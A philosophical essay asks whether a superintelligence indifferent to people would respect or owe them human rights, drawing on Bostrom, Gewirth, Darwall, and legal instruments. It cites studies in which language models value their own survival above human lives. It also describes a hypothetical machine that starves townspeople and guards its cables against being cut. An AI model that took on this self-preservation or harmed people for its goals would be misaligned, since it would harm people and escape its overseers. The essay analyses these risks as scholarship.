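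Wikler begins with people who have mild intellectual disabilities, who manage well on some farms and do not seem slow to themselves or to others. In a city they may struggle with leases, loans and official forms, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities. Courts then take away some of their rights in order to protect them. Wikler asks what would happen if most people became far more intelligent and rearranged society again, so that today's average adult could no longer cope. Could the enhanced majority, with humanitarian intentions, rightly deprive everyone else of their rights? Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the answer, "In a word: yes." *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the editors' introduction to the same book, calls the answer tentative and says it holds at least under certain circumstances.

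This threat differs from the others because competence depends partly on a person's surroundings. Even if her mind stayed as good as it is now, a woman who runs a hospital today might be unable to sign a contract safely in an economy where machines draft and trade thousands of them a second. A guardian can refuse to let his ward sell her house while believing that she is his moral equal. Wikler's argument likewise does not assume that the woman matters less, so threshold views of moral status cannot help her.

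*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) answers Wikler from classical liberalism, the tradition that puts individual freedom first. It argues that liberals may let competent people restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, but may not let enhanced people restrict ordinary people's liberties. This is persuasive as long as ordinary people can still manage their lives. Wikler's case assumes they can't, so a liberal also has to say whether the majority may build a world in which others cannot cope.

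Wikler doubts that anyone has a natural right to self-determination strong enough to rule out every arrangement that disadvantages the less talented. That is plausible for small disadvantages, since no society could avoid them all, but much less so for an arrangement that would put almost every human being under guardianship. Human rights law has also moved away from the practice that Wikler used as a model. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to give them the support they need to use it. By that standard, the woman who could not follow the machines' contracts would be entitled to an adviser who explained them, and the final decision would be hers.

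Superior intelligence also helps more with achieving goals than with choosing them. A superintelligence could probably tell the woman how to double her savings. Whether she should spend them on her daughter's wedding depends on what she cares about, and being better at finance would not entitle a machine to decide that for her. But good advice can turn into control if she can never check it. Agar warned that a benevolent power beyond human comprehension would still rule over people, and Hughes (2026) applies this warning to machines in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. Hanson asks people who think their superior minds justify ruling others whether they would accept being ruled by enhanced minds of the future.

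Wikler's argument does not support an indifferent superintelligence, because guardianship is justified only by the good of the person under it. The machine that takes the farmland is not trying to help the residents, so it could not use their incompetence as a justification, even if they could no longer understand the economy around them. A machine that cared about them could use that justification, and it might take over their bank accounts, votes and choice of work before anyone saw it as a threat.

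## Whether reason would lead a superintelligence to respect humans

The machine on the farmland understands the townspeople better than any human could, but it does not care about their lives. Some philosophers think this indifference would be a mistake in reasoning. If reason by itself leads to concern for others, a superintelligence would respect human rights because of its intelligence.

Risse notes that Hume and Kant disagreed on this point. Hume thought reason could tell people how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. Someone who wants gin will put down her glass if she learns that it contains petrol. But if she wants most in life to count blades of grass, then on Hume's view no fact or proof could show that she is wrong to want that. Kant thought reason forbids every rational being from treating another merely as a means.

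### Intelligence without concern

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied a view like Hume's to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" for skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, which *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* proposes calling "efficiency" instead. A machine could use this skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a highly intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

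The thesis is easier to defend than Hume's theory, because it could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some moral beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, a superintelligence might lack the faculty it needed to form those beliefs, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning his week to satisfy it.

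A Kantian can therefore accept that an indifferent superintelligence is possible and still call it irrational. The thesis also leaves open how likely such a machine is.

Some critics reply that even humans can step back and ask whether their goals are reasonable, so a superintelligence surely could. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung agrees that it could, and that it might know which goals are moral, but argues that it would usually have no reason to adopt them. If the machine on the farmland started to care about the residents, it would give up the land, which would set back its present goal. It therefore has a reason not to start caring about them.

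Dung also discusses the argument that intelligence is linked to moral insight because few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and in danger, and two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. Even if clever people tend to be better people, the same might not be true of a machine, which might lack the human sympathies they start with.

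### Caring a little

A superintelligence might not need to care much about people for them to live very well. If it controlled a galaxy, a billionth of its resources could be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope in "Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would acquire a preference just because the idea appeared in its training data. They also consider the case where an AI did end up with a faint preference, one among billions, for "free people getting what they want".

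Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if a superintelligence cared about people, its other preferences would distort how it did so. People who love nature would still remove some parasites from it if they could, and an AI that liked having humans around might want to edit them too. Caring about people could also mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. It might copy human brains into a simulation and never intervene, so that the first person to control the simulation became a permanent dictator. The two writers offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, which they think a rushed effort to build superintelligence would probably miss.

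This is a good reason not to expect a wonderful future from a small amount of concern, but human rights require less than that. A machine could leave the town its fields and courts while having a very odd idea of what people want, so the target for respecting basic rights should be wider than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The machine would still have to care about living people, rather than edited or simulated ones, to leave them any land.

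### The argument from valuing one's own reason

Risse sketches a Kantian argument that an intelligent being contradicts itself if it mistreats other rational beings. According to this argument, things have value only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who values anything must also value the capacity to choose that gives things their value. Other rational beings have the same capacity. The machine that starves the residents to build its computers therefore destroys in them something it must value in itself.

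Risse thinks a superintelligence that followed Kant's reasoning might set a moral example for humans, who evolved in small groups and often care little about strangers. Risse also thinks humans are arguably rational enough for this reasoning to protect them, no matter how much smarter the machine was.

An indifferent machine could reject the argument at two points. It could deny that choosing gives things their value. It might think that finding prime numbers is worthwhile whoever chose to do it, and that its own capacity to choose is only a useful tool. Or it could value its capacity to choose because the capacity is its own, as a man can treasure his eyesight without caring about a stranger's. Allan Gibbard made a related point against Christine Korsgaard's modern version of Kant's argument. He imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula who aimed to cause as much suffering as possible. Korsgaard's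 view implies that this Caligula has not thought hard enough about why he values anything, but it is difficult to say where he contradicts himself.

Risse admits that many able philosophers reject the Kantian argument and that nobody knows how a superintelligence would judge it. Agreement among superintelligences would not necessarily help people. *What might superintelligences value?*, published by Oxford University Press, suggests that rational machines might all come to share the same values, perhaps after discovering some purpose to the universe, and that humans might be irrelevant to that purpose. Machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly disregard people. To rule this out, a Kantian needs an argument for protecting people in particular, and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he had one.

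### Gewirth's proof

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth argued that anyone who acts at all must, to be consistent, grant rights to everyone else who acts. The argument starts from the agent's own point of view. In a slightly simplified form, based on the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, it runs:

1. I act for purposes that I regard as worth achieving.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
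3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So others should not interfere with my freedom and well-being, which means that I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So all agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

"Worth achieving" has no moral meaning here, since a burglar also thinks his burglary is worth achieving. Well-being includes life, health and food, and at higher levels protection against theft and access to education. Gewirth's rights also require agents to help others who cannot secure these things themselves, if the agents can help without a comparable loss to themselves. If the proof works, the machine must not take the farmland, because the residents need it for food and the machine could build in the desert.

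Bostrom's work lends some support to the claim that every agent has certain general needs. He argues that machines with very different final goals would mostly have reasons to keep running and to keep their goals unchanged, since both would make them more likely to achieve those goals. But a machine might not need to achieve its goal itself. If a copy could do the job better, the machine could accept being deleted, so its freedom and well-being might matter less to it than a human's do to her.

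A superintelligence might also try to keep the right for itself by saying that it has the right because it is superintelligent, not because it is an agent. Gewirth's answer to this kind of argument, applied here, is that the machine claimed the right because it needs freedom and well-being in order to act. It would need them just as much if it were less intelligent, so it can't consistently say that it would then have no right to them. This answer is convincing as long as needing these things does give an agent a right to them.

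Most critics object to the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess player may need her queen to win, and do all she can to keep it, without thinking that her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. In the same way, a superintelligence can want people not to cut its cables, and stop them if they try, without thinking that they would wrong it. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that a claim to a right, unlike a claim to need something, presupposes socially established rules.

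Gewirth's defenders reply that the right in step 4 is only what the agent must demand for the sake of its own purposes, and not yet a moral right. This makes step 4 easier to accept but step 6 harder to reach. If the machine's demand rests on its own purposes, consistency requires it to admit that the residents have equally good grounds, given *their* purposes, to demand that it leave them alone. But it can admit this without leaving them alone, just as the chess player can admit that her opponent has good grounds to protect the queen and still take it.

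Philosophers still disagree about Gewirth's proof. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* defends it. The philosophy professor who wrote the essay may have ignored Gewirth for years because MacIntyre's objections seemed strong, but later decided that they were aimed at a position Gewirth did not hold. But even Deryck Beyleveld, who wrote a book defending the proof, acknowledges in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012) that it has met with "widespread scepticism".

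Strictly, Gewirth concludes only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them. His conclusion would also leave out people who will never be able to act for purposes, such as the woman whose abilities would never develop.

### What the computer checked

Philosophers still argue about Alan Gewirth's proof, even though a computer has verified it. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) translated the argument into formal logic and checked it with Isabelle, a program that confirms whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before. Their original version showed that each agent must claim the right for itself. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must accept that every agent has the right. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason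 with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that a standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

Isabelle can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to prove his conclusion, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add some. One is that anything an agent must regard as good just because it is an agent ought to come about if it is possible. In their commentary on the proof in *Theory GewirthArgument*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, they describe this as the intuitive idea of "seeking the good" and as the weakest sufficient premise they had found.

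An indifferent machine would reject this premise, which turns "good for me" into "ought to be". It can agree that its freedom is good for it, and that it should protect that freedom if it wants to achieve anything, while denying that anyone else ought to do anything about it. The "ought" in the formal version does not specify whose purposes it serves or who has to act. Once the premise is accepted, only a few more steps lead to a duty on everyone not to interfere.

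Another added premise treats interference and impossibility as equivalent, so whenever something is impossible in the circumstances, somebody is interfering with it. If a drought made it impossible for the residents to live well, this premise would imply that someone was interfering with their well-being, even if nobody had done anything. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wanted to show that computers can represent a complex ethical theory, and did not claim to defend this one. Their check is valuable partly because it clearly shows what a sceptic has to deny.

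*Safety without alignment* (2023) gives a more hopeful view. It argues that Gewirth's principle binds any human or artificial general intelligence if we accept his argument, and presents the checked proof as a step towards moral machines. Engineers might build a machine that accepted all the premises and could not act against the conclusion, but it would respect people because they built it that way. A machine built differently could be just as intelligent without accepting the premises.

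### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that intelligence leads to ethics without assuming that Kant was right. Suppose engineers tell a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. It has to know whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the machine must work out for itself what its goal is.

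It is puzzling how a machine could correct its own goal. If it uses some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the machine can aim for coherence. It adjusts its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they all fit together, as people do when they work out what they really want from a career.

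A coherent plan has to remain consistent over time. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a woman called Hortense, who has the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. To save money, Hortense books an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her plan conflicts with what she will later want, and Petersen thinks that a machine must avoid this kind of conflict by cooperating with its later versions.

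Software can copy, split and merge itself, so there may be no sharp line between a machine's later self and a separate successor with the same goal. Petersen extends this idea back to the machine's designers. The machine is carrying on a project they started, so it should consult what they wanted. They would almost certainly not have wanted it to make paperclips at the cost of everyone who might use them. The designers' goals are connected with other people's, so the machine ends up trying to make everyone's goals cohere, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

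The backward step is doubtful because a machine could understand what its designers wanted without wanting it too. A daughter may know that her parents raised her to be a violinist, understand why they wanted it, and become an engineer without being incoherent. A machine could also make its goals fit together by ignoring other people's goals as easily as by including them. Petersen's idea is more promising for a machine whose goal is unfinished. If the machine on the farmland had to work out what its computers were for, it might discover that they were supposed to serve people like the residents.

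Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical at about 30%. As an exception to the argument, Petersen accepts that people would be in serious trouble if engineers could specify a paperclip completely, down to its alloy, shape and size, because the machine would then have nothing to learn about its goal.

### What indifference would show about human rights

Suppose a superintelligence has thought for a long time and remains indifferent to people. Some would take this as a sign that human rights were an illusion, reasoning that a much better judge than any human had considered them and rejected them. How much should its indifference change anyone's mind?

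Suppose someone is 90% confident that humans have rights that every rational being ought to respect. In 1,000 situations like hers, humans would have such rights in 900 and lack them in 100. Suppose also that reason usually leads to concern for those who deserve it, so that a superintelligence has a 10% chance of being indifferent to humans if they have such rights and a 90% chance if they don't. It would then be indifferent in 90 of the 900 situations where humans have such rights and in 90 of the 100 where they don't. If she learns that the superintelligence is indifferent, she should lower her confidence that humans have such rights to 50%.

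If a machine's goals are independent of moral truth, however, her confidence stays at 90%. Perhaps 70% of superintelligences would be indifferent to humans whether or not humans had rights. The machine would then be indifferent in 630 of the 900 situations where humans have rights and in 70 of the 100 where they don't. Humans have rights in 630 of those 700 situations, or 90%.

She probably doesn't know which of these suppositions is correct. If she uses Petersen's 30% for the chance that reason brings concern, and treats this as a separate question from whether humans have rights, an indifferent superintelligence would lower her confidence in rights from 90% to about 86%, and her confidence that reason brings concern from 30% to about 10%. For someone who starts with these views, it would mainly be evidence that Kant was wrong about reason, and only slight evidence against human rights.

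More machines would affect her confidence in human rights only if they reached their views independently. If reason leads to concern for humans, a second, independent machine that was indifferent to them would reduce her confidence from 50% to 10%. But if two companies had trained their machines in much the same way, the second machine would add little evidence.

These percentages measure how confident she should be, not how strong the rights are.

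### Why trained goals need not track moral truth

There is a good reason to think that a trained machine's goals would be independent of moral truth. In training, a program repeatedly adjusts a model so that its outputs score better on some measure, such as whether it finished a task or people liked its answer. Suppose two worlds contain the same tasks and the same people giving the same scores, but humans have rights in only one. Training would produce the same machine in both. Dung also offers some tentative reasons to think that a superintelligence's goals would not depend on its intelligence if it were made with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it.

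A machine has a reason to correct its mistakes about physics whatever its goals are. If it misjudges how much weight steel can bear, for example, its bridges fall down. But even if it is morally wrong for the machine to want the farmland, taking it causes no problem by the machine's own standards.

Conversely, trainers who believed in human rights could produce a machine that cared about people even if those rights were an illusion, so a kind superintelligence would not show that they were real. A sceptic may add that evolution and upbringing shaped human moral beliefs in much the same way. That could be a reason to start with less than 90% confidence in human rights, but it does not make the machine's indifference stronger evidence against them.

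Moral truth might still influence training through the people who score the machine's behaviour. If they are good at recognising what others are owed, they will tend to reward behaviour that respects it. The machine's attitude would then be evidence about its trainers' judgement, and indifference would suggest that they had failed to pass on what they believed.

### Seeing no reason and being unmoved

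An indifferent machine might never consider whether people have rights, because the question is irrelevant to building computers. It might consider the question carefully and find no reason to respect them. Or it might conclude that people do have rights and still build on their land, just as a doctor may smoke despite knowing more than her patients about the harm it does.

The machine's indifference would be evidence against human rights only if it had looked for a reason to respect humans and found none. Even then, people would want to see its reasoning, since it might have lacked some faculty needed to answer the question. If the machine sincerely agreed that the residents had rights but didn't care, its judgement would support their case. It would build on the farmland in the same way in all these cases, so people could not work out its opinion of human rights from its behaviour.

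A machine could report what a sound moral argument implied without being at all motivated to act on it, just as someone with no taste for wine can learn which bottles the experts prize. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is motivated to some degree, so they would say the machine had only learned to use moral words correctly. They may be right about what counts as a moral judgement, but using the words correctly would be enough for the machine to report what the argument implied.

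### What present models prefer

Existing AI systems offer some evidence about how values change as machines become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and made it choose one, then repeated the question with the order reversed.

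From these choices they estimated a value and a margin of variation for each outcome, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. If one outcome's value is higher than another's by the combined variation of the two, the model should choose it about 84% of the time. When such values predict a model's choices well, its preferences form a consistent ranking. Larger models were more consistent. The largest had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes that the researchers sampled.

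The values that Mazeika and colleagues found were less reassuring. In some cases, models valued themselves above humans. The researchers also calculated exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. Human rights belong to everyone equally, so any rate between lives other than one to one is a bad sign. The more capable models had more consistent preferences but still lacked equal concern for people, much as Hume would have expected.

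Later tests make it less clear that a model has one fixed set of values. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models a similar choice among 50 outcomes, but asked each model to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, and saving lives generally stayed above receiving money, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied considerably. For a typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life nearly doubled from one task to another. Rankings were especially unstable for human lives and for the models' own survival.

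Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked outcomes very differently depending on its task. When writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other conditions. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the task had changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user expected.

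Choosing between descriptions also differs from acting on a preference. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated this kind of measurement with seven models and found rankings that correctly predicted 94% of new choices on average, but it also reports a gap between those rankings and the models' behaviour. How a model ranks its own survival against human lives may therefore not predict whether it would act to preserve itself or protect people.

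None of these studies directly tests Kant's view. Developers train their models on human writing and then reward them for considerate answers, so a model that shows concern for people may have got it from training rather than from reasoning. A fairer test would compare models of increasing capability that nobody had rewarded for being considerate. If the more capable ones still came to care about people, that would be some evidence against Hume's view.

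## Whether an indifferent superintelligence could owe humans anything

An army that burns a town's crops violates people's rights, but a flood that ruins the same crops does not, because a flood has no duties. The machine on the farmland is like the army because it plans, compares alternatives and knows who will starve. But it may also be like the flood, because perhaps nothing anyone said could make it care about those deaths.

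If the machine has no duties either, the residents have no claim-rights against it, even if they have full moral status and its status is no higher than theirs.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor classified machines by their relation to ethics. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions help or harm people, so even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks a customer's balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can work out what ought to be done in many situations. Moor imagined one distributing aid after a hurricane, perhaps more fairly than human officials would. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something).

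Moor suggested that a robot without full agency would be only "causally responsible" for harm, and that people could simply repair it, as they would a car with bad brakes.

The machine on the farmland is hard to place among Moor's types of agent. It could do an explicit agent's reasoning better than any human and work out exactly what the residents were due. But Moor's explicit agents act *from* ethical principles, and this machine doesn't. Like some people, it might also be conscious and free and still not care. Risse expects several types of agency to appear between the explicit and the full kind, but an indifferent superintelligence differs from Moor's examples in another way, because it can judge well without being motivated by its judgements. Moor did not treat this motivation as a separate feature.

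Moor also pointed out that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, and thought a robot might make good ethical decisions without them too. That is plausible, but being to blame for bad decisions may require more, since people don't blame a chess program when it blunders.

### The comparison with psychopaths

Some people also seem to reason well without being moved by moral reasons. Philosophers discuss an idealised psychopath who is good at getting what he wants but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) examines the popular comparison between psychopaths and AI systems and finds that both are "amoral" yet "rational", although psychopaths are conscious and today's AI systems have not been shown to be. When researchers asked psychopaths why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some answered that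 it isn't socially acceptable, as if it were bad manners. Jack Henry Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath, wrote that he knew a range of emotions only through words and reading. A machine trained on human writing might know about compassion in the same way.

*Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two camps. One holds that people are morally responsible if they can reason about what to do and govern themselves accordingly, which psychopaths can. The other holds that they must also be able to grasp and respond to moral reasons.

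*Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert, 2021) belongs to the first camp and argues against the philosophers Gary Watson and Dana Nelkin. Watson thinks a psychopath can be cruel, but that holding him to account makes no sense because he cannot understand a moral demand. Nelkin denies even that he is cruel. She borrows Watson's imaginary creature Psychlops, whose only practical judgements are about what is tasty and how to get it. Psychlops might eat someone without any contempt, and Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show more ill will than Psychlops does.

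Talbert imagines two people who each injure you to get something they want, without considering whether this is justified. One is a psychopath who could not have seen that it was wrong, while the other could have. Both knew the same things about what would happen to you and acted for the same reasons, so Talbert doubts that the second person's unused ability to see the wrong makes only that person a proper target of resentment.

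Levy (2014) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* that even psychopaths who know what morality requires cannot intend the kind of harm that deserves full blame. Something similar might be true of a machine that had never had anything it minded losing. It would intend for the residents to starve, but might have little idea of what starving means to them beyond the effects of starvation.

The comparison with psychopaths may also excuse a superintelligence too much. Nelkin distinguishes people who fail to notice moral facts from people who notice them and don't care, and she thinks real moral vice involves not caring. A superintelligence might recognise that the residents' deaths were a reason not to build, and build anyway. It would then be more like Nelkin's knowing wrongdoer than like her psychopath. If it could only predict which acts humans would call wrong, the comparison would be fair.

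### The case that understanding is enough

People's duties to others do not normally end when they stop caring about them. A landlord who feels nothing for his tenants still owes them their deposits. If indifference cancelled duties, anyone could escape their duties by becoming callous.

Unlike a flood, the machine also makes a decision about the residents. It forecasts the deaths, compares the farmland with the desert and chooses the farmland. T. M. Scanlon, whom Nerantzi quotes, observed that someone who cannot see why injuring another person should count against an action is still taking the position that it doesn't count. The residents can object to the machine's choice as well as to its results. The machine would understand them if they said that 5,000 lives obviously matter more than a slightly flatter site.

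Criminal law generally holds psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and that others consider it wrong, whether or not they feel that it is. A superintelligence would easily pass the same test. Nerantzi does not conclude that AI systems should stand trial, since the capacity to suffer may also matter. But someone who thinks courts are right to convict psychopaths cannot excuse a machine merely because it lacks moral emotions.

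The landlord example is less helpful than it looks. The thought that his tenants are entitled to their deposits could lead him to return them, even if it never does. If no thought about his tenants could ever affect what he did, it would be less obvious that he owed them anything.

### The case that an agent must be able to respond

The philosopher Stephen Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, studies duties that one party owes to another. If a woman promises to drive her neighbour to hospital, only he can insist on it, release her from the promise, or forgive her if she forgets. A duty not to destroy a beautiful landscape might be different, because it may not be owed to anyone.

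Darwall was writing about people, but his account can be turned into an argument about the machine:

1. If the machine owes it to the residents not to take their land, then taking it is wrong, other things being equal.
2. An act is wrong only if whoever does it would be to blame for doing it without an excuse.
3. To blame someone is, in part, to address a demand to them.
4. It makes sense to address a demand only to a being that can recognise it as legitimate and act on it for that reason.
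5. So if the machine cannot do this, it does not owe it to the residents to leave their land alone.

Step 4 requires more than the ability to change course under pressure. Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, explains that someone who makes a demand of this kind expects the other person to accept it as a reason, not to obey out of fear of retaliation. The residents might make the machine withdraw by threatening to cut its cables, just as fire makes a tiger back away, but this would not show that the machine had accepted their demand as a reason.

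Step 2 is easier to doubt. Suppose a man shoots his neighbour under the delusion that the neighbour is a bear. The man is not to blame, but many people would say that he violated his neighbour's right to life. Darwall could answer that the delusion is an excuse, and that only those who are normally answerable for their actions, as a tiger is not, need excuses.

This answer has a consequence that is very hard to believe. If a psychopath really had no ability to respond to moral demands, he would not have violated the rights of the woman he attacked, though she would have suffered a terrible harm. A defender of Darwall can say that real psychopaths seldom lack this ability entirely. As Watson notes, they live among other people as colleagues and relatives, and many of them can follow rules. But engineers might build a machine that could not respond to moral demands at all.

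So it matters what kind of indifference the machine has. If it could respond to the residents' complaint but always puts its computers first, it would have duties to them on either view, and would violate their rights. The two views give different answers only if nothing it could learn or hear would ever make it respond to the complaint. The machine would not count as able to respond just because its engineers could rewrite it to care, since a surgeon might one day be able to do the same to a tiger.

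Darwall's conclusion seems the better one for a machine that nothing could move. The residents could insist, forgive it or release it from its duty, but none of this could change how it saw them. Any apology it sent them would be another means of keeping them away from the cables. Talbert is probably right that they could still feel something close to resentment, because the machine deliberately acted against their interests, but the feeling would not give them anyone to hold to account.

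### Having no duty and having permission

If a machine could not have duties, it could not defend taking the farmland by saying that it had acted within its rights. It would have what Hohfeld called a privilege, but a privilege in this sense is only the absence of a duty. A river likewise has no duty to stay within its banks, and nobody concludes that it is entitled to flood the fields.

The residents could also try to stop it without first showing that it had done anything wrong, just as they could build a dam. If the machine had moral status, they would have to take its interests into account and perhaps switch it off instead of destroying it. Duties can run in only one direction, as Darwall allows for very young children and animals.

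This also means that people can have rights without being able to answer for their own conduct. A newborn baby has claims as long as there is someone who can owe her something, and so does the woman whose abilities would never develop.

### Claims against other people

People who say that a right holds against everyone mean everyone who can have duties. Each of the town's 5,000 residents has a claim against the other 4,999 not to be killed, and the same claim against billions of people elsewhere. The arrival of a being that owes them nothing does not cancel any of these claims, so the man who killed his neighbour for the last sack of grain could not excuse himself by saying that the machine had no duties. People already have rights against one another even though viruses and hurricanes owe them nothing.

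The residents also have claims against whoever built the machine. A zookeeper who lets a tiger loose in a village wrongs the villagers, even though the tiger doesn't. Risse warns that "the AI decided" could become a new way for powerful institutions to escape responsibility, and wants the law to give clear duties to those who develop, deploy and operate AI systems. These people would still be responsible if the machine turned out to be a moral agent, just as someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder along with the killer.

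A legislature could make the machine a legal person, like a company, without deciding whether it is a moral agent or, as Risse points out, whether it is conscious. Many legal writers think punishing something that cannot suffer would be pointless, but a fine might still influence a machine that needed the money for computers, if a court could collect it.

### Duties before such a machine exists

Governments have duties to protect people even before anyone builds an indifferent superintelligence. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, explains what the right to life in the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires. The Committee monitors how states apply the Covenant. Its comments are not binding in themselves, but courts and governments give them weight. According to the Committee, states must take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life,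 including threats from private companies. A state that fails to do so can violate the right to life even if nobody dies.

The Committee also tells states to prepare for disasters such as hurricanes, earthquakes and massive cyberattacks. States have duties concerning hurricanes even though hurricanes are not moral agents, so they can have duties concerning superintelligence without knowing whether it would be a moral agent.

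The Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions about who would be legally responsible for their use, and that states should not develop or use them until it has been established that their use would comply with the right to life. Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against such weapons, adds that the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute gross violations. Prosecution is hard if no human decided to fire.

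The Committee was writing about weapons, but its reasoning also seems to apply to any other system that has no compassion and could kill on a large scale, such as an indifferent superintelligence built to design computers. The makers of such a system should have to show that it is safe before they switch it on, because afterwards there may be nobody to hold responsible and no way to undo the harm.

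A state that a superintelligence has overpowered cannot be obliged to protect anyone, but it can be at fault for letting itself become too weak to do so. Similarly, a lifeguard who gets drunk before her shift cannot save a drowning swimmer, but she has still failed him. States would have to meet most of their obligations to people while they still control the laboratories that develop AI.

Companies have responsibilities under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They should identify as early as possible how their activities could harm people's rights, and deal first with harms that are especially severe or could become impossible to remedy. The Principles are not a treaty, but these responsibilities apply even where governments do not enforce them. Risse argues that the Principles apply to AI, and that companies must therefore work now on giving AI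 systems values that fit with human ones. Risse also lists questions that companies should ask, including how victims would get a remedy. If an AI system might leave no victims alive to compensate, the company has a very strong reason not to go ahead.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty that binds the states that join it once it is in force for them. Those states must assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The Convention has large gaps. It does not cover national defence, and it gives governments some choice about how to deal with private companies. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. That exception could matter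 because a dangerous machine might escape from its developers before they released it.

In late 2026, political leaders spoke more openly about losing control of AI. In a statement published by the British Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction. A week earlier, Al Jazeera reported, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks. Neither statement creates a legal duty, but states have to guard against threats they can reasonably foresee, and a government that has publicly described a threat will find it hard to claim later that it was unforeseeable.

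### Who wronged the town

Suppose the company that built the machine had tested it in simulations, where it regularly took land that people needed to survive. The directors read the results and released it anyway, and a government inspector who had the same report did nothing. The directors and the government would have violated the residents' rights, whether or not the machine could owe anyone anything. The government would have failed the residents even if the machine had ended up taking desert land instead of theirs.

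Whether the machine was a moral agent would matter most if no human was at fault. Suppose instead that the company and the government took every reasonable precaution, and that nobody could have foreseen the machine's indifference. If the machine could respond to moral reasons, it violated the rights of everyone it starved. Otherwise, nobody violated anyone's rights, just as nobody would in an unforeseeable flood. Other people would still owe the survivors food and shelter.
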